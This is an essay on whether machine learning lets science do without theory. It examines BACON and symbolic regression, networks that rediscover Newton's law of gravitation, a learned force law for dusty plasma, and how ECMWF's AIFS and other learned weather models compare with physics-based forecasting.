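Google Flu Trends was not quite an example of the science without models that Anderson described, because it relied on assumptions, as every method of learning from data does. In the July 2025 version of *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews uses "theory-free ideal" for the belief that scientists should minimise or even eliminate theory in their research, where "theory" includes any prior knowledge or concept of the subject. Andrews argues, partly from the no-free-lunch theorems, that machine learning comes no closer to this ideal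 than older methods. People also need a concept even to count several observations as instances of the same thing, Andrews adds, and the numbers in a data set mean nothing until someone interprets them. Hempel had made a related objection to narrow inductivism. In the flu case, someone had to choose to estimate doctors' visits and decide that one value of α would be adequate for the whole country.

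Andrews supports the argument with two case studies. The first is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Its designers supplied it with related sequences from other species, because parts of a protein that change together in evolution may touch each other. They also wrote a loss function that penalises chemically implausible shapes. Andrews attributes the program's success to this use of existing knowledge.

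In the second case, biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells. To plot the data, they reduce the thousands of numbers for each cell to a few dozen, and then to two with t-SNE or UMAP, programs designed to keep similar cells close together. They read the clusters in the plot as groups of related cells. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested the method on a shape they already knew. The plot hid the shape and showed groupings that weren't there. Supporters had recommended the method as free of human bias, and Andrews thinks this ideal encouraged them to mistake products of the method for discoveries about cells.

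The two cases differ in testing as well as in their use of theory. AlphaFold's designers could check their predictions against shapes that other scientists had measured, but the biologists usually had no correct picture to compare with theirs. Strict testing might therefore explain much of the difference in results, and a program with less chemistry built in might also have succeeded if its designers had tested it as strictly.

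Andrews shows that theory always plays a role, but not that scientists need as much of it as before. Andrews argues that asking how much they need makes no sense, because theoretical support for an inference is "neither quantifiable nor scalar". But we can sometimes tell that one method uses more theory than another without measuring either. Ginsberg and colleagues considered removing queries unrelated to flu before the search began, but decided against it for fear of losing valuable data. If they had removed those queries and changed nothing else, they would have made all the same assumptions plus one more. Andrews also calls AlphaFold "deeply theory-laden", which is hard to understand unless theory comes in degrees.

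The kind of theory can also change. Google's assumptions would have worked just as well for estimating hay fever or unemployment, whereas an epidemiologist who divides a population into people who can catch flu, people who have it and people who are immune assumes something about flu in particular. Andrews grants that machine learning changes where theory enters, and that much of the interpretation may be finished before the modeller receives the data, but replies that computer simulation and statistical sampling brought similar changes. That is a good reason not to call the change unprecedented, but it could still be large. Anderson was wrong that scientists can do without assumptions, but they may often be able to predict well with very few assumptions about the subject itself, as Google did for the winter of 2007–08.

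## Planetary orbits

Physicists have known the law of gravity that governs planetary orbits since 1687, so researchers can test whether a program that predicts orbits has also found that law. Google's flu formula could be checked only on its numbers, because nobody knows of a law that connects web searches with flu.

Johannes Kepler worked out in the early seventeenth century that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. In 1619 he published what is now called his third law. If D is a planet's average distance from the Sun and P is the time it takes to go round, then D³/P² is the same for every planet. Isaac Newton later explained this with the law of gravitation, which states that any two bodies attract each other with a force

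F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The third law follows easily if we treat orbits as circles. A body that goes round a circle of radius D in time P accelerates towards the centre at 4π²D/P². Gravity from a Sun of mass M produces an acceleration of GM/D². These must be equal, so D³/P² = GM/4π², which is the same for all the planets because they share one Sun. Jupiter's moons have a constant 1,047 times smaller, because Jupiter has 1,047 times less mass. The Moon's orbit gives GM for the Earth, and dividing that by the square of the Earth's radius implies that objects near the ground fall at about 9.9 metres per second squared, close to the measured 9.8. Kepler's law says nothing about falling objects.

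### BACON and Kepler's third law

From the late 1970s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues wrote a series of programs called BACON that looked for laws in tables of numbers. Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, lists the rules of the first version. If a quantity has the same value in every row, the program declares it constant. If two quantities increase together, it tries their ratio, and if one increases as the other decreases, it tries their product. It also checks for straight-line relationships. Here are the steps for three planets, with distances measured in Earth–Sun distances and periods in years:

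| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.438 | 2.280 | 1.000 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) increase together, so the program divides D by P. D/P decreases as D increases, so the program multiplies those two and gets D²/P. D²/P increases as D/P decreases, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P². This value hardly varies between planets, so the program reports that it is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

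Mercury's 0.998 counts as equal to 1 only if someone has set how much error the program allows. The first version of BACON avoided this problem by using three invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. The programmers admitted that they had contrived these figures to fit. A later version used realistic figures for six planets. Heeffer writes in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that the programmers also thought they could imitate scientists' mistakes by allowing a large error at first and then reducing it. They counted Kepler's third law among the cases where someone had accepted a loose fit before finding the right formula.

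They also claimed that Newton's law needed no further induction. If we write k for Kepler's constant, then P² = D³/k, and the acceleration 4π²D/P² becomes 4π²k/D². The acceleration therefore varies inversely with the square of the distance, and the only inductive step is the one BACON can perform. The algebra is correct, but the table of planets doesn't contain the formula for acceleration in a circle, or the idea that a planet moving at a steady speed is accelerating at all. Both come from mechanics.

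Heeffer argues that Kepler did not find the law by looking for patterns in a table, and that the programmers misjudged what historical data were like. The best example is the data on refraction, the bending of light when it enters water. BACON also rediscovered the law of refraction, after the programmers had supplied the sines of the angles. For many centuries the main authority on refraction was a table by Ptolemy. For light that enters water at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, it gives 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees inside the water. The increases are 7.5, 7 and 6.5, and they keep shrinking by exactly half a degree to the end of the table. Someone had evidently adjusted the measurements to fit an arithmetical pattern. A program that fitted curves to this table would have found a quadratic formula that matches every entry exactly but is wrong. At 80 degrees it gives 50, and the true figure is a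 little under 48.

### Can a program introduce a concept?

Hempel argued in 1966 that no mechanical rule could supply the new concepts in scientific theories, and he took up the subject again in *Thoughts on the Limitations of Discovery by Computer* (1985). BACON's programmers had an answer to his 1966 argument. *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery*, their report on the fifth version, describes the core of the program as rules for detecting numerical relations and proposing new terms to express them. The fourth version had already introduced density, specific heat and mass this way, in addition to conductance.

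Alai replies that a property introduced like this is known only by the one effect it accounts for, like saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. For example, BACON could account for the orbits of both planets and moons by assigning the number 1 to the Sun and 1/1,047 to Jupiter. In Newton's theory, the same number also determines how fast things fall near Jupiter's surface, which BACON would have no reason to expect. This is a fair criticism of what BACON produced, but I see nothing in the rule itself that limits a property to one effect.

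 If its table had also included falling speeds, the program could have found that one number for each body works for both.

Later programs have gone somewhat further. *Deep Learning Applied to Scientific Discovery* (Vervoort, Shevlin and colleagues, 2021) describes SciNet, a neural network that compresses observations into a few numbers and answers questions using only those numbers. In one experiment, its makers trained it on a weight that bobs on a spring and gradually comes to rest. Of the three numbers available, it used only two, which corresponded to the stiffness of the spring and the strength of the damping. When given the positions of planets as seen from the Earth, it stored them as seen from the Sun. Its makers had not specified a Sun-centred view, although a person still had to recognise what the stored numbers meant. King considers it an unresolved challenge for machines to invent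 concepts that their designers did not specify.

Alai also reports a simpler complaint by the philosopher Donald Gillies, that BACON found only laws people already knew. King thinks this misses the program's importance, which lay in breaking part of scientific discovery into explicit steps. The programmers themselves guessed that scientists spend only 1 to 10 per cent of their time inducing laws from data.

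### Newton's law from thirty years of positions

BACON's task is now called symbolic regression, the automated search for a short formula that fits data. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) describes how one widely used program, Eureqa, does this. The program combines variables, constants and operations at random, and searches repeatedly for the combination that fits best. It cannot try every combination, because ten symbols can form ten trillion different strings of length 13.

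Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark made the search easier in *AI Feynman* (2020) by exploiting features that formulas in physics tend to share. Their program checks the units of each quantity. It also trains a neural network on the data to find simplifications. For example, if only the difference between two positions matters, the program can replace two variables with one. They tested it on tables of numbers generated from 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, including Newton's law of gravitation. It recovered all 100, while Eureqa recovered 71. However, the data for gravitation included the force, whereas astronomers record the position of Mars and cannot measure the force on it directly.

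In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013, and kept the last three years for checking. They trained a graph network, a neural network arranged as points joined by lines. Each point is a body with one adjustable number, and each of the 465 lines joins two bodies. A single neural network calculates a vector for every line from the two bodies' numbers and relative position. To predict a body's acceleration, the program adds up that body's vectors and divides the sum by the body's number.

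In this arrangement, the arrows act as forces and the numbers act as masses. After training, the researchers applied symbolic regression to 500 examples of the arrows. The program tested over a hundred million formulas and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its added complexity. Newton's law of gravitation received the highest score.

| What the researchers built in | What the programs found |
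|---|---|
| Acceleration is force divided by mass (Newton's second law) | The force is proportional to both masses |
| The forces two bodies exert on each other are equal and opposite (Newton's third law) | The force decreases with the square of the distance |
| Only relative positions matter, and no direction in space is special | The force acts along the line between the bodies |
| Each body has one fixed number, which is 1 for the Sun | The values of the other masses and of G |

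The network's estimates of the masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula derived from it and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The network's predicted orbits drifted from the true ones after several months, while the formula with refitted masses predicted orbits as well as Newton's law with the correct masses. In this case, preferring short formulas made the model more accurate as well as readable.

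Lemos and colleagues describe their data as real observations, but the data include positions for Neptune's moons every half hour, far more often than anyone measures them. NASA calculates such positions from equations of motion, including gravity, that it has fitted to much sparser observations. The program therefore recovered a law that had already helped to produce its data, much as a program given Ptolemy's figures would have recovered the arithmetic of whoever adjusted them. Unlike Ptolemy's, NASA's figures agree extremely well with what telescopes and spacecraft record, so a seriously different law would not have fitted the observations either.

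### "Explanation in, explanation out"

Beisbart describes the study as "explanation in, explanation out". The researchers can say that their network contains an explanation of the orbits only because they used explanatory knowledge to build it. Beisbart grants that recovering the forces among so many bodies is a significant achievement, but says the researchers did it within a framework that was already Newtonian mechanics.

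One reply is that the framework does not determine the law of gravitation. Suppose the force between two bodies grew in proportion to their distance, as it does with a spring. Newton's second and third laws would still hold, and the same graph network could have represented this force. But every planet would then take the same time to orbit the Sun. The data ruled out this force and every other force that does not fit the observed orbits. Newton also had his laws of motion before he had finished arguing for gravitation, and we don't usually say that he only recovered what he had assumed. However, this reply cannot show that a program would have arrived at the idea of force by itself.

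Symbolic regression showed that certain numbers in the network match the values of Newtonian forces. Beisbart objects that the network does not recognise them as forces, and that they are forces only because people interpret them that way. But this objection seems to count equally against a textbook formula, which explains orbits because readers know what the letter F stands for. Lemos and colleagues had at least fixed in advance what the arrows would do in the calculation, so they did not come up with their interpretation only after seeing the results.

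Beisbart is mainly concerned with ordinary networks, which researchers train without building in knowledge of the subject. We learn little about those from the study by Lemos and colleagues.

### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. A foundation model is a large network trained on one broad task and then adapted to others. Theirs was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million adjustable parameters. For each solar system, it received a sequence of 1,000 positions and learned to predict the next one. On systems it had not seen, its R², the share of the variation that its predictions account for, was above 0.9999.

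To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers examined its inductive bias by retraining copies of it on 100 small data sets. In each data set, the answers depended in a simple way on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine an orbit in Newton's theory. A network that represented orbits in those terms should have extended the answers to new cases accordingly. Instead, the retrained copies often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

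They then gave the network the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did badly. In a larger test, they retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions in five separate samples. This produced five different formulas, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and did not depend on distance. As a check, they replaced the network with a simple method that looked up the most similar known cases by their true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so it had not caused the earlier failure.

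The network could not have learned the planets' masses from the orbits, just as Lemos and colleagues could not pin down the mass of Mercury. The simulations leave out the planets' pull on one another, and the Sun hardly moves, so a planet's mass has no visible effect on its orbit. This could be an objection to the test, but Vafa and colleagues had largely allowed for it. In the larger test, they gave the network two known forces from each system, so that only the distance was left to vary. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which visibly move. Its formula was also wrong, because the force decreased exponentially with distance.

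A different objection seems stronger to me than

 the one about masses. The researchers generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time and does not mention forces. A network that had learned only Kepler's geometry could have predicted every orbit perfectly. Kepler would have failed the test as well.

The same study found a similar pattern in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. These networks almost always proposed legal moves. When the researchers retrained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The networks had learned as much about the board as they needed to propose legal moves.

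Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models whose training data certainly covered Newton's law: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions in five solar systems, with ten known force values for each system, and most of its predictions for the remaining values were poor. This result is less informative than the others because they did not tell the models that the values were forces, and because much stronger models have appeared since.

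### Two positions or a hundred

*From Observation to Insight* concludes from the failure that researchers cannot count on extracting explanations from a network after training and must encourage them during training. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) had already tried this in *From Kepler to Newton*, with much weaker assumptions than Lemos and colleagues used.

Liu and colleagues first examined how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only roughly learned which intervals were close together, so it could hardly have calculated distances accurately. They gave their own networks continuous coordinates instead, but small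 errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the networks to correct such errors.

The networks now predicted orbits well, but they still used Kepler's approach rather than Newton's. Giving them fewer past positions as input changed this. In Newton's mechanics, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one if the star's mass is known. Take a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where GM is also 1. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now, 0.2 time units later, at (1, 0). With no force on it, it would repeat the same step and reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity accelerates it towards the star at a rate of 1, which shifts it by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. A network given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, but one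 given only two has to compute something like this shift.

Liu and colleagues checked how well a weighted sum of numbers inside each network could reproduce the force, and did the same for the measurements of the ellipse:

| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer context also predicted better over many steps, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A programmer who chose the network with the better score on held-out orbits would therefore choose Kepler's method over Newton's.

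A planet that collides with something would be a better test. After the collision, the planet is no longer on the ellipse its earlier positions belong to, so a network that relies on those positions should make errors. A network that uses two positions should recover as soon as both come from after the collision. Strevens's deletion procedure also removes the earlier positions, because the star's mass and the planet's present position and velocity are enough to deduce where it goes next. Liu and colleagues expect Newtonian networks to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation.

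Their result is also narrower than the one it answers. Every orbit in their data has the same central mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the mass of the star, which cannot be inferred from two positions. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the test with small data sets or extract a formula. They found that the force can be read from inside the network, but Vafa and colleagues had warned that such readings don't show which quantities a network uses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing what to look for, which would be an obstacle if the law were unknown.

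### Forces in a dusty plasma

Physicists had no exact law for the forces in a dusty plasma, a gas of charged particles with specks of dust floating in it. Saturn's rings contain such plasma. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023; later version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues floated between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in argon plasma above a metal plate and tracked their movements in three dimensions. The spheres are negatively charged and mostly repel each other, but ions streaming down past each sphere leave a positively charged wake beneath it, which attracts other spheres.

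The researchers assumed that each sphere's horizontal acceleration is the sum of three parts: pairwise forces from the other spheres, a force from the surroundings, and drag proportional to the sphere's speed. They trained a separate neural network for each part. Like Lemos and colleagues, they built in Newton's second law, but they left out the third because the plasma can carry momentum away and the forces between two spheres need not be equal and opposite. This let them find that, for two nearly identical spheres at different heights, the force on one was about twice as strong as the force on the other at the shortest distance.

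In all five experiments the networks accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in acceleration on data held back from training. This shows only that the three parts add up correctly, since one part could be too large and another too small. To check the parts individually, the researchers calculated each sphere's mass in two ways, once from the drag and once from the forces between spheres. The two sets of masses agreed closely, although they came from different networks.

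To obtain charges, they fitted the networks' forces between spheres at the same height to a standard formula:

force = (A/r) × (1/r + 1/λ) × e^(−r/λ)

Here r is the horizontal distance between the spheres, A depends on their charges, and λ is the screening length, which measures how quickly the plasma weakens the force. If λ is very large, the formula reduces to A/r², the same form as gravity. In these experiments λ varied by a factor of almost three. It depended on the size of the spheres as well as on the plasma, whereas physicists usually assume that it depends only on the plasma.

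The charges were more surprising. According to the usual theory, a sphere's charge is proportional to its diameter. Its mass is proportional to the cube of the diameter, so the charge should vary as the mass to the power 1/3. The measured powers ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and were higher at higher gas pressure. The heaviest type of sphere had about four times the mass of the lightest, so a power of 1/3 would give it 1.6 times the charge, and a power of 0.80 would give it 3.1 times.

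To check whether the method had produced these powers by mistake, Yu and colleagues simulated spheres that did obey the 1/3 rule and had similar wakes, then analysed them the same way. The method recovered the simulated masses and charges accurately, which makes such an error less likely. The trend with pressure is less certain, because the five experiments covered only three pressures.

This partly answers both Gillies and Beisbart. The researchers did not know the result beforehand, and it contradicted a theory they had reason to expect would hold, so it can't simply have been an assumption they put in. But they did put in a good deal, including the standard formula, which they found to be only approximate. The powers are also, for now, an unexplained regularity, as Kepler's third law was until Newton. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are the obvious candidate for an explanation, since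 the powers increase with pressure, but existing theory implies that collisions should reduce the charge on larger spheres and push the power below 1/3.

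## Weather forecasting

Meteorologists have known the main equations of the weather, which follow from Newton's laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy, since the nineteenth century. For decades, the only good forecasts several days ahead came from computers that solved these equations. Since 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has also run a neural network that does not explicitly apply them, and it is more accurate than the equation-based forecasts for most variables. Unlike the physicists who studied dusty plasma, forecasters already had a theory when they began using machine learning.

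### Solving the equations

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each one. It calculates how these will change over the next few minutes and repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast day. Suppose the wind blows from the west at 36 km per hour, and the air is 1 degree cooler for every 100 km farther west. An hour later, the air in a box has come from 36 km away and is 0.36 degrees cooler than the air it replaced. If sunlight adds 0.5 degrees in the same hour, the box ends up 0.14 degrees warmer. The wind changes too, because differences in pressure accelerate the air and the Earth's rotation deflects it. The Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids, describe these changes. Many clouds are smaller than a box, so programmers use approximate formulas for their average effect,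 which are one source of error.

Small errors in a weather model's starting conditions grow as the model runs, so forecasters run it many times from slightly different starting conditions. They call this set of runs an ensemble. If 10 of 50 runs produce frost, they can put the chance of frost at about 20 per cent.

### Learning from past weather

ECMWF calls its physical model the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) and its learned one the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). AIFS starts from the same estimate of the current atmosphere as IFS, with values for 13 heights on a grid with points about 30 km apart. As ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains for a related model, the network has three parts. An encoder converts the input into an internal description, a long list of numbers with no assigned meanings. A processor turns this into a description of the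 atmosphere six hours later, and a decoder converts the result back into temperatures, winds and other variables. The program feeds this output back in to forecast the next six hours, and after 60 rounds it has a 15-day forecast. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, makes 51 such forecasts four times a day.

According to *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, ECMWF trained AIFS ENS on 38 years of reconstructed past weather and eight years of the weather estimates from which IFS started its forecasts. Each training example pairs the weather at one time with the weather that followed.

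The loss function affects what the network predicts. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 18 or 22 degrees, with equal probability. A network trained to minimise the squared error of a single forecast will predict 20, a temperature that won't occur, because the squared error is then always 4. Predicting 22 would give an error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, an average of 8. AIFS ENS instead minimises a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies to a whole ensemble of forecasts. In its simplest form, this is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two forecasts drawn at random with replacement. Whichever temperature occurs, an ensemble of two forecasts of 20 degrees scores 2, while an ensemble of one forecast of 18 and one of 22 gets a better score of 1. Training with this score favours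 ensembles that reflect how uncertain the weather is.

ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has 5 to 15 per cent lower errors than IFS for most variables in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. For rain, AIFS gains up to a day, so its four-day forecast can be as good as a three-day forecast from IFS. AIFS is also much better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones, though it tends to underestimate their strength. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports that the ensemble version runs on a single graphics processor in less than a minute.

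IFS is also improving. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that an upgrade in November 2024 raised its medium-range scores outside the tropics by several per cent. ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026.

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 is another candidate for the most accurate system of late 2026. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the IFS ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, its CRPS was 25 per cent better than the ensemble's, and that of WeatherGen, an earlier Google model, was 17 per cent better. The paper did not test AIFS, so it does not show whether AIFS or WeatherNext 2 is more accurate. A simple statistical correction of the IFS forecasts improved their CRPS by 14 per cent. Part of the networks' advantage may therefore come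 from removing systematic errors that the physical model makes at particular places, rather than from better representing how weather develops.

### Physics in the training data

AIFS and most similar networks learned from ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. The reconstruction includes temperatures at points on a 30 km grid where nobody measured them. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) explains that ERA5 uses a version of IFS, and that ERA6 will use a newer version on a grid more than twice as fine.

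Suppose the IFS model gives a temperature of 12 degrees at a place in the Atlantic and a buoy there measures 14. If the model's typical squared error is three times the buoy's, the best weighted average gives the buoy three times the model's weight, and the result is 13.5 degrees. Where there is no buoy, the estimate depends on the model and on observations from elsewhere. ECMWF combines the model with all the observations from a period of several hours at once. It searches for the starting state from which the model's equations produce the best fit to those observations.

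A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns from data that the equations have already shaped, as did the network of Lemos and colleagues that recovered Newton's law. This influence of theory is easy to overlook if one looks only at the network's design. Theory enters more obviously through the starting estimate that AIFS needs from IFS for every forecast, and through the limits that ECMWF has built in to prevent the network from predicting negative rainfall.

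The physics in the data cannot fully explain the networks' success, because a perfect imitation of IFS would make the same errors as IFS. In the reanalysis, new observations repeatedly correct the model before it drifts far from the real weather. A network trained on the corrected states can learn what happened next in cases where IFS alone would have made a wrong forecast.

ECMWF is also testing whether a network can forecast the weather without learning from the reanalysis. Its AI-DOP prototype, a version of AIFS, learns only from measurements by satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other instruments, which a program has arranged on a grid. Its input for each forecast is the latest 30 hours of measurements, in five steps. ECMWF reports that experiments have produced skilful forecasts several days ahead, although the model so far uses only some of the available observations. If such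 a network came to match AIFS, it would show that the regularities needed for prediction can be learned without the physical model, which had been a convenient way to fill gaps in the data.

### Artificial storms and small errors

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024), Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested how Pangu-Weather, an early learned model from Huawei, responds to conditions unlike any in its training data. They gave it the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any real day's weather, and added artificial disturbances. A disturbance in the winter jet stream over the Pacific grew into a realistic storm with fronts. An area of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it was strong enough, but not if the researchers first set the humidity to zero. Hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, so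 the model's dependence on humidity agrees with physical theory.

In physical weather models, even tiny errors in the starting state grow very fast at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Tobias Selz and George Craig found that tiny errors did not grow this fast in the neural network Pangu-Weather, so someone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the weather has no such limit. When the initial errors were about as large as those in real forecasts, the network behaved much like a physical model. It may have learned how disturbances large enough to affect its score develop, but little about smaller ones. Newer networks trained on ensembles might do better.

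Researchers can also check whether a network's outputs are physically consistent with one another. In air at rest, the pressure at any height supports the weight of the air above, so the layer between two given pressures is thicker when it is warmer. Between 1,000 and 500 hectopascals, each extra degree of average temperature adds about 20 metres. If a network raises that temperature by 10 degrees but the thickness by only 50 metres, instead of about 200, its forecast is physically implausible. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) applies 25 checks of physical structure to forecasts of 820 heatwaves, cold spells, storms and heavy rains from 2022 to 2025. Among the six learned models it covers, those with similar errors in individual variables could differ considerably in physical structure. FengWu did best on heat, while Aurora did best on the balance between pressure and weight in cold spells. Passing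 such a check shows that a network's output agrees with a physical law, but the network could pass by copying patterns in its training data, which also agree with the law.

### Record-breaking heat

Record-breaking weather seems a natural out-of-distribution test, since by definition nothing as extreme has happened before at that place and time of year. Studies of it have reached opposite conclusions. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, trace much of the disagreement to how researchers keep score. They compared three learned models with a single high-resolution run of IFS, using 708 starting times in 2022. A record was any value beyond the range for 1979–2017 at the same place in the same month. For heat, the results were:

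| Model | Actual records missed (%) | Predicted records that did not occur (%) | Records predicted for each actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, single run | 46.9 | 65.1 | 1.52 |
| Aurora | 73.2 | 29.4 | 0.38 |
| GraphCast | 69.9 | 49.8 | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6 | 49.8 | 0.37 |

The learned models missed more records, but they also raised fewer false alarms. The example of 18 or 22 degrees shows why. If the old record is 21, a network that always predicts 20 will miss every new record, though one occurs half the time. A single run of a physical model produces 18 or 22, so it catches some records and wrongly predicts others. IFS does better when researchers look only at days when a record occurred, because this excludes false alarms. It often does worse on a score that includes them, but that score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. When Biegert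 and colleagues separated out such differences, they found that the models contained roughly similar amounts of information about coming records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind.

Comparing whole ensembles avoids this problem, because an ensemble can include both 18 and 22. Wessel and colleagues scored the probability each ensemble gave to a heat record by its squared distance from 1 if the record occurred and from 0 if it did not. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 per cent better than the IFS ensemble, and WeatherGen scored 21 per cent better. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45 per cent of records were hotter than all 50 IFS forecasts, while 9 to 17 per cent were hotter than every WeatherNext 2 forecast. The simple correction of IFS missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2 but predicted too many.

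These figures depend on which reconstruction of the weather the forecasts are compared with. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimates, which contain 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 are in both. Against ERA5, IFS was better than the two networks on some measures. Wessel and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The networks still did better, but by a smaller margin, missing 50 to 52 per cent of records compared with 62 to 63 per cent for IFS.

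Even so, weather that sets a local record may have occurred elsewhere in the training data. London reached 40 degrees for the first time in July 2022, but Seville had often been that hot, and a network may apply what it has learned in one place to another. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out a failure to extrapolate beyond the training data. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed every tropical cyclone of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale, from the past weather data used to train a network called FourCastNet. The network forecast ordinary weather as well as a version trained on all the data, but could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, it had some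 success with category 5 storms there. It could transfer what it had learned between oceans but not from weaker storms to stronger ones. A physical model needs no examples of strong storms, because the same equations apply to storms of any strength.

### A forecast as an argument

Beisbart asks what someone learns from such a network about *why* the weather does what it does. Suppose a network predicts a temperature of 31 degrees in Vienna on Thursday. In Beisbart's two-premise form, the forecast is:

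On Monday the atmosphere has the temperatures, pressures and winds given in the input. Thursday's weather depends on Monday's as specified by the function the network computes. Therefore it will be 31 degrees in Vienna on Thursday.

Accounts of explanation differ on what such an argument needs in order to explain the temperature as well as predict it. Beisbart asks whether premise (d) meets the requirements of any of these accounts, without choosing between them. The table compares premise (d) with the premises of a physical model.

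| What an explanation might need | Physical model | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| A law | The premises include the Navier–Stokes equations, which follow from laws of conservation | (d) is not a known law, though it may be possible to break it down into premises that include one |
| A cause | The equations state how differences in pressure accelerate air | Pressure is an input, but users do not know how the network uses it |
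| A mechanism | The steps represent processes such as heating and the movement of air | The steps are operations on numbers with no assigned meaning |
| A unifying pattern | The same equations apply to many other fluids | (d) applies only to the weather |

Beisbart concludes that users typically cannot tell whether the network meets any of these conditions. Nobody can follow every step of the network or of a physical simulation, but the simulation's programmers know which laws they put into it. People lack a description of what the network does in terms of air, heat and water.

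Beisbart also argues that to understand why something happens, people need a correct explanation, good reason to accept it, and the ability to reason with it. A forecaster might have good reason to believe that the network contains the right explanation but still not know what it is, just as people can trust that a friend knows where the party is without knowing themselves.

Beisbart grants that running a network several times with different inputs can help to identify a cause. For example, a forecaster might lower the humidity in the input and find that the network no longer predicts a thunderstorm. In a study by Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger, a machine-learning model of the Earth's average temperature reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included human influences such as greenhouse gases. This method works only if the model has the right relationship between input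 and outcome, and if the changed input is not a proxy for a cause that the model omits. It also identifies only one cause and does not show how that cause produces the effect.

This fits the hurricane experiment well, since Hakim and Masanam could interpret the result because meteorologists already knew why moisture matters. Beisbart allows that, even without such knowledge, success over an extremely broad range of cases might one day be evidence that a network contains an explanation, but thinks that present networks are too narrow. The failure with category 5 storms supports this caution, at least for FourCastNet.

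### Whether opacity is the obstacle

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, is the main limit on understanding. She thinks people worry too much about what happens inside neural networks.

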